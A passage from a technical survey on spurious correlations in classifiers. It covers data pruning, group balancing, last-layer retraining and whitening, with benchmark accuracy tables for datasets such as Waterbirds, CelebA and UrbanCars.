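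4. **Select the conflicting examples.** Split the data into two clusters using the biased model's losses, and take examples from the high-loss cluster up to the size of the subset.
5. **Fill the remaining places from the other cluster.** For a large subset, take the examples whose core feature is easiest. For a small one, sample evenly across levels of difficulty to keep some variety.

The correction in step 2 puts the second model where a network normally ends up after learning the shortcut. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the correction adds 2.94 to that label's score relative to the other. When p = 0.95, this equals the logit from the cue alone, so training does not push the second model to learn the cue again. If the biased model gives the correct label a higher probability than that, the conflicting examples dominate the gradient.

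The table shows worst-group accuracy with subsets of 10%. Colored-MNIST has p = 0.995 here. In the image datasets MetaShift and UrbanCars, the surroundings are the cue.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored-MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, balanced by class | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| All data, balanced by group | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
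| Random 10%, balanced by group | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen by the method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, balance alone can account for the result. A tenth of the data is about 480 images, and 240 images conflict with the cue. If the method finds them all, they make up half the subset, which gives an effective p of 0.5. A random subset balanced using cue labels did slightly better, but the method got almost the same result without those labels.

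Finding every conflicting image in Colored-MNIST would lower p only from 0.995 to 0.95, so the choice of aligned images probably matters. The comparison with random balanced selection is uncertain, though, because that baseline had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs.

Some standard selection methods do even more damage than taking random 10% subsets, which reduces the data without changing p. When Fazla and Hashemi kept the 10% of images with the lowest early training error, worst-group accuracy fell to 39.9% on Waterbirds and to zero on Colored-MNIST, because these easy images are mostly aligned. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) also found that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers.

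The final training run takes little time, but the developer first has to train two models on the full dataset. The method therefore saves time only if several later runs use the same subset.

### Pruning the examples that carry the cue

Removing a small number of training examples can be enough to prevent a shortcut if the network learns the shortcut from those examples. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 CIFAR-10 training images of one class, 0.2% of the training set. They then added the same line to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

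When the 100 images were the easiest of their class, the network misclassified almost no test images. It learned the line in the first few epochs but later stopped relying on it. When the 100 images were the hardest, the network misclassified nearly all the test images, at least with the most visible line, and its reliance on the line persisted or grew. In both cases, the line appeared on the same number of training images and never on an image from another class.

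A plausible explanation is that the network soon classifies easy images correctly from the object alone, so they produce little further gradient for learning the line. Hard images keep producing a gradient, and the line is the easiest way to reduce their loss.

The same pattern appeared in a version of CelebA where the task was to recognise gender and 10% of the men, but none of the women, wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses clearly raised accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the images of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help.

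How to prune without cue labels depends on the strength of the cue. If the cue is weak, images that contain it are spread evenly over all levels of difficulty. In that case, Mulchandani and Kim discard the hardest images from every class, which removes the harmful ones without identifying the cue. They measure difficulty by the error early in training, so the only extra computation is a short preliminary run.

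With a strong cue, the same procedure would strengthen the spurious correlation because the hardest images are mostly conflicting ones. In the running example, if the hardest 500 images included 400 conflicting ones, removing all 500 would leave 9,400 aligned and 100 conflicting images and raise p from 0.95 to 0.99. For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use cue labels and prune only within the aligned groups.

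This version reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 74.8% and 65.9% for standard training. They call the results state of the art, but their table lists a higher accuracy for group DRO on MultiNLI, 77.7%. They also made the two Waterbirds classes equal in size, which may explain part of the gain on that dataset. The main difficulty in practice is deciding whether an unknown cue is weak or strong, since the wrong choice removes the examples that the network needs most.

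Pruning has to happen before training. Yang and colleagues trained networks on data with a rare cue, then deleted the examples that contained it and trained for another 70 epochs, as many as in the original run. The networks still relied on the cue about as much as before.

### Comparisons under equal tuning

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which method is best. Mulchandani and Kim list group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.0%, *SAGE* lists it as 89.9%, and Fazla and Hashemi list it as 91.4%. This 5.4-point spread is nearly twice the 2.8-point average gain reported for progressive data expansion. Mulchandani and Kim list progressive data expansion at 90.3% on Waterbirds, about the same as Fazla and Hashemi got with ordinary training on group-balanced data.

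Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, gave seven methods the same tuning budget. They used style transfer to redraw photographs in styles such as "cloud" or "autumn leaves", and made one style the usual companion of each class. If there are K classes and K styles, and each rarer combination has a fraction μ of the images of the common one, then

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)μ)

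With two classes, their values of μ correspond to p = 0.95, 0.91 and 0.83. For each method and setting, they ran 15 hyperparameter searches and five final runs, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and balanced validation data with style labels.

Simple balancing performed well on nearly all of the eight datasets. Subsampling and reweighting by group were competitive with group DRO. Among the methods that did not use style labels in training, balancing the classes worked about as well as Just Train Twice. At p = 0.95, subsampling by group was the best method on six of the eight datasets, often by a wide margin, even though it discards about 90% of the images. At lower p, the methods performed more similarly.

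Mussard and colleagues suggest that group DRO can put too much weight on small, noisy groups, a problem that fixed balancing avoids. Giving every method the same 15 searches may have put Just Train Twice at a disadvantage, since it had five settings to tune and the simpler methods had three. But a developer with limited computing time would have the same difficulty tuning it.

With 12 classes and 12 styles, no method that trained without style labels clearly beat standard training. Mussard and colleagues suggest that greater diversity reduces bias. Another possible reason is that, at μ = 0.1, the share of conflicting images rises from 9% with two classes to 52% with twelve.

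The choice of tuning target also matters when there are many groups. On the bird dataset with 64 groups, subsampling reached a worst-group test accuracy of 84.2% when tuned for the single worst group and 94.2% when tuned for the average of the three worst. Tuning for the average helped on five of the six datasets tested with this many groups.

The benchmark uses artificial cues and only pretrained networks, but other comparisons have produced partly similar results. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) found that group balancing could beat existing methods when all were evaluated the same way. But *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that a more complex method had the best worst-group accuracy on four image datasets, after a random search over every method's settings.

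The case for balancing is weakest when very few training examples conflict with the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared methods on small datasets with very strong correlations. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds images edited just enough to change the model's prediction, performed most consistently. It creates new examples that break the correlation, while weighting can only reuse the few that exist. The study applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, so it did not test how well the method works when used from the start of training.

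When the cue is known and a few hundred examples conflict with it, subsampling by group is a sensible first choice. It is fast, adds no settings to tune and gives a baseline that any more complex method should beat. However, it balances only the labelled cue, and *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. The test set should therefore also vary any other cue the developer suspects.

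## Correcting a model that has already learned the shortcut

A developer can sometimes correct a shortcut in a trained network by replacing only the last layer, without retraining the rest. This can work when the earlier layers represent the core feature but the last layer gives it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the method as Deep Feature Reweighting, though it is usually called last-layer retraining. It takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for large ImageNet models.

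### The procedure

1. Freeze the network and discard its last layer.
2. Collect examples that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from every combination of label and cue. This normally means discarding most of the aligned ones.
3. Run these examples through the frozen network and store the values of the last hidden layer.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the stored values, with a penalty on large weights. Choose the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on separate data.
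5. Repeat the fit on several random balanced subsets and average the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues used ten.
6. Test the result on conflicting examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

For two classes, step 4 minimises

average of −log σ(y·(w·z + b)) + τ‖w‖²

where z is the list of stored values for one example, w and b are the new weights and offset, and τ is the strength of the penalty. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 values in its last hidden layer, so there are only 2,049 numbers to fit.

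The examples used to correct the network should be new to it, because it may have memorised the training images that conflict with the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results with held-out data than with reused training data.

### The original evidence

Kirichenko and colleagues first checked whether networks that rely on the background still recognise birds. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different values of p. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

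| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| p = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| p = 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Raising p greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary images but hardly affected accuracy on grey ones. However, a network fine-tuned only on birds against plain grey (last row) did about as badly on ordinary images as the one trained at p = 0.95, so some of the errors at p = 0.95 may come from cluttered images rather than the shortcut.

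Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured how much retraining the last layer helps in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a standard network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the accuracy of a network trained with group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no group-balancing or class-balancing method they tested beat standard training by more than one or two points after last-layer retraining. Much of the benefit of those methods therefore seems to come from how the last layer weights the features.

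The quality of the network mattered more. Worst-group accuracy after retraining rose roughly in line with ordinary accuracy, and the choice of pretraining had a large effect. With a stronger pretrained network, ConvNeXt, worst-group accuracy after retraining reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

### What retraining changes

Qiu and colleagues compared the average last-layer weight on neurons for the cue with the average on neurons for the core feature. They could do this because their Boolean networks have mostly separate neurons for the two.

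| Last layer | Parity: core, cue | Ratio | Staircase: core, cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53, 0.97 | 1.6 | 1.38, 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Refitted on data with the correlation | 0.57, 0.16 | 3.6 | 0.17, 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57, 0.01 | 57 | 0.17, 0.01 | 17 |

The penalty shrank all the weights, but balanced data brought those on the cue neurons close to zero. The two largest ratios are imprecise because a weight reported as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. The cue neurons remain after retraining, so fitting another last layer to correlated data could bring the shortcut back.

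Retraining improved accuracy most when Qiu and colleagues applied it early in training. The best cue score falls as the network learns the core feature, so retraining has more reliance on the cue to remove early on. But the core feature may become easier to decode with more training, so an early checkpoint may not give the best corrected model.

Qiu and colleagues also write that the boost is largest with just a small amount of balanced data. However, the experiment they cite varies the aligned share of the retraining data, p, not the number of examples, so it supports the narrower conclusion that the first reduction in p helps most. The cue-only logit follows the same pattern, falling by 0.81 when p goes from 0.9 to 0.8 but by only 0.41 when p goes from 0.6 to 0.5. A developer who can't balance the data exactly should still benefit from a partial correction, but the experiment doesn't show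 how few examples are enough.

### Later limits and improvements

Some researchers had reported that retraining on held-out data helps even when that data has the same imbalance as the training set. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the balance of the two sets separately. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On all four standard benchmarks, retraining without any balancing either did worse than standard training on all the data or differed from it by no more than the variation between runs.

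They traced the earlier gains to two causes. On CelebA and CivilComments, a poor class-balancing method had weakened the original networks, which left more room for a new last layer to improve them. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the official validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

Qiu and colleagues did see an improvement after retraining on correlated data, but they used a heavy penalty that favours few non-zero weights, whereas Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty. The penalty may explain the difference in results, and the table above suggests that it is a weak substitute for balanced data.

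Balance doesn't always require cue labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting, one of the methods that Hill and colleagues examined, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γ × probability the original network gives to the correct label)

with an additional correction for class size. Suppose this probability is 0.95 on aligned examples and 0.05 on conflicting ones. Setting γ to about 3.3 then gives each conflicting example 19 times the weight of an aligned one, which balances data with p = 0.95. Like Just Train Twice, the method works only if the network's errors are mostly on conflicting examples.

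A 2026 improvement changes the features before the fit. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point out that a penalty on large weights favours directions in which the features vary a lot. If we rescale every direction to have a variance of 1, the ordinary penalty becomes

τ × sum over directions of (weight on the rescaled direction)² / (original variance)

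The regularization penalty for using a direction with a variance of 100 is a hundredth of the penalty for using one with a variance of 1. If the cue dominates the variation between images, the fit will favor it. *Whitening* removes this bias by rescaling and decorrelating the features before the classifier is fitted.

Whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary class-balanced linear classifier on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, without group balancing. It also improved last-layer retraining on group-balanced data for Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to that method on CelebA or MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be a simple, high-variance feature, in which case whitening would have nothing to correct.

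Their theorem also shows that whitening removes the advantage of size, but the cue remains useful when the core feature is noisy. It covers a linear classifier with more noise inputs than training examples, where the core feature and the cue are equally noisy relative to their size. At p = 0.95 and a noise variance of 0.1, the core feature contributes about 0.73 to the score and the cue about 0.23, regardless of the cue's size. Squared error gave the same weights in the earlier example with overlapping components.

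### When a new last layer is not enough

Retraining the last layer can't recover a core feature that the network doesn't represent. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on images that placed a simple cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, above a harder core feature. When the cue matched the label in every training image (p = 1), every network scored 0% on its worst group. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy when the core feature was another pair of digits or two types of clothing, but it failed when the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck. At p = 0.95 and 0.99, retraining came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the cue, even on the photographs.

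At p = 1, the core feature receives no gradient once the network has fully learned the cue, but it receives some before then. If the core feature is easy, this may be enough for the network to learn it, which could explain the successes at p = 1.

Qiu and colleagues found partial failures at lower p. The table converts their core correlations to balanced accuracy on their two hardest tasks.

| Task | Trained without the correlation | Original network | After last-layer retraining |
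|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult staircase, p = 0.9 | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Cat or dog beside a vehicle, p = 0.95 | 85% | 69% | 78% |

Retraining recovered about 30% of the loss in the first case and 54% in the second. The shortcut had slowed learning of the core feature so much that, with limited data, the network never fully represented it.

Retraining may also fail if the same units carry both features. Suppose the core feature shifts the last hidden layer's activations in one direction and the cue shifts them in another. A linear classifier can ignore the cue by using only the part of the core direction that is perpendicular to the cue direction. This keeps all of the core signal if the directions are at right angles, but only half of it if they are 30° apart, so noise causes more errors. If the directions coincide, no last layer can separate the two features.

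It is less of a problem for the core and spurious features to share neurons than to share a direction. Qiu and colleagues removed the few neurons that had large weights for both features, refitted the classifiers and tested them again. Balanced accuracy on the core feature fell from about 92% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 91% to 90% on CelebA, so the shared neurons helped, but the classifiers didn't depend on them.

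Sometimes the network represents the core feature in an earlier layer and loses it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Which layers contain the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They divided four types of image network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They then trained networks in pairs, side by side, with the first network trained entirely on data with a shortcut. The second network shared the first one's early blocks, but they trained its later blocks on matching data without the shortcut.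 Any extra error that remained in the second network had to come from the shared early blocks.

The cues were a digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. In the main experiments p was above 0.99. The table shows error rates for a pretrained ResNet-18 on test images without the correlation. The last two columns are calculated from the contributions that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

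| Dataset | All blocks trained without the correlation | All blocks trained with it | Only the last layer trained without it | Last two blocks trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 25.3% | 9% | 5% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 7% | 3% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 9% | 6% |

Across all four types of pretrained network, training only the last layer on clean data removed 67–88% of the added error, and training the last two blocks removed 92–99%. A developer would probably get smaller reductions from ordinary last-layer retraining, because the clean training here used as many examples as a full training run.

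The reverse experiment kept the early blocks from a clean network and trained only the last layer on data with the shortcut. This produced almost none of the added error on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, and up to 18% of it on CelebA. A clean last layer therefore fixes most of the problem, though clean features fix more, nearly all of it. Multiple blocks contribute to the shortcut. The earlier ones make the cue easy to read, while the later ones lose some of the core feature and give too much weight to the cue.

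In the small vision transformer that Tsoy and Konstantinov examined most closely, the strength of the correlation mainly affected the last layer. On CIFAR-10, raising p from about 0.94 to 0.99 increased the added error from 5.2 to 14.1 points, but the part of that error that a clean last layer could not remove grew only from about 1.9 to 2.7 points.

Retraining only the last layer leaves more error in networks that started from random weights than in pretrained ones. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights on Waterbirds had an error of 36.7% with the shortcut and 7.1% without it. A clean last layer would have reduced the error to about 17%, compared with 7% for the pretrained network. The best layers to adjust also varied between datasets and architectures, so there is no fixed rule for how much of a network to retrain.

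### More than one shortcut

Balancing the retraining data for one cue leaves any other cue correlated with the label. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* describes UrbanCars, a dataset for measuring the effect of this. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars. Each image shows a car against a background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the label with probability 0.95, independently of each other, so both conflict with it in one training image in 400.

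The paper reports how far accuracy drops when a cue conflicts with the correct label. The table shows the accuracies calculated from these drops. "Ordinary accuracy" weights each test group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Cues labelled | Ordinary accuracy | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | not used in training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
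| Last-layer retraining | background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Subsampling by group | background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling by group | both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Correcting for one cue made the network rely more on the other. The effect was small with last-layer retraining and very large with subsampling, which reduced accuracy on images with a conflicting object from 86% to 56%. A likely reason is gradient starvation, since more gradient is left for the other features, including the second shortcut, once the background loses its advantage.

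Last-layer retraining with labels for both cues reduced the drop in accuracy for each kind of conflict, but partly because ordinary accuracy fell by eight points. Accuracy on images with one conflicting cue also fell.

Methods that infer the cue from early errors also switched from one shortcut to the other. After one epoch, the standard network's predictions agreed with the background on 83% of balanced images and with the object on 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When its first model trained for one epoch, Just Train Twice reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. Training that model for two epochs reversed the effects.

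The same paper also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. ImageNet-W adds a similar watermark to every validation image, which reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across a wide range of models was 10.7 points. On pictures of cartons, the watermark raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points.

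The researchers then retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. The network relied less on texture, but the watermark's benefit on carton images rose from 30 to 36 percentage points. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, much less convincing than the UrbanCars results, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and a six-point rise is three images.

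Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each type of altered image, such as one with a different background. Another classifier estimates which type of change a test image contains and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method scored 94.6% when only the background conflicted with the label, 94.0% when only the object did, and 90.8% when both did. It doesn't need cue labels for each image, but the developer must know every cue and be able to alter it. The comparison with last-layer retraining is uneven because the ensemble could train the whole network on UrbanCars.

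Fazla and Hashemi later reported worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars as a single figure, which doesn't show whether the model's reliance shifted from one cue to the other.

### Checking the correction

The test images should be new to both the network and the replacement layer, and the same images should serve before and after retraining. The useful comparisons are:

- accuracy on aligned examples, to see what the correction costs
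- accuracy on conflicting examples, separately for each class and each suspected cue
- accuracy when several cues conflict at once
- accuracy of the new last layer on the balanced examples used to fit it
- accuracy of a reference network trained without the correlation, if enough suitable data exists

Comparing accuracies is safer than comparing gaps, since a gap also shrinks when the model gets worse on aligned examples.

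| Result after retraining | Probable cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting accuracy rises close to the reference | The old last layer gave the cue too much weight | Keep the corrected model |
| The new layer fits its own examples well but does much worse on new conflicting ones | Too few balanced examples | Add examples or strengthen the penalty |
| Accuracy rises for one cue and falls for another | Reliance has moved to the second cue | Balance both cues and repeat |
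| Conflicting accuracy stays well below the reference, even with more balanced examples and a well-tuned penalty | The last hidden layer lacks a usable core feature | Retrain more of the network |

The last result should prompt full retraining, though there is no established threshold for "well below". By this test, the standard Waterbirds network needs no further work, because its 91.1% after retraining is close to the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by training on balanced data. The difficult staircase network does need full retraining, because it reached 81% against a reference of 88%.

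Before retraining the whole network, the developer can fit the same kind of classifier to the output of each earlier block. If one of these classifiers is clearly more accurate on conflicting examples, the later blocks have lost the core feature, and retraining only those blocks may be enough. If all of the classifiers do badly, the developer should train a new network on balanced data, preferably from pretrained weights. Continuing from the old weights is riskier, since Yang and colleagues' networks still relied on a rare cue after 70 more epochs of training without it.
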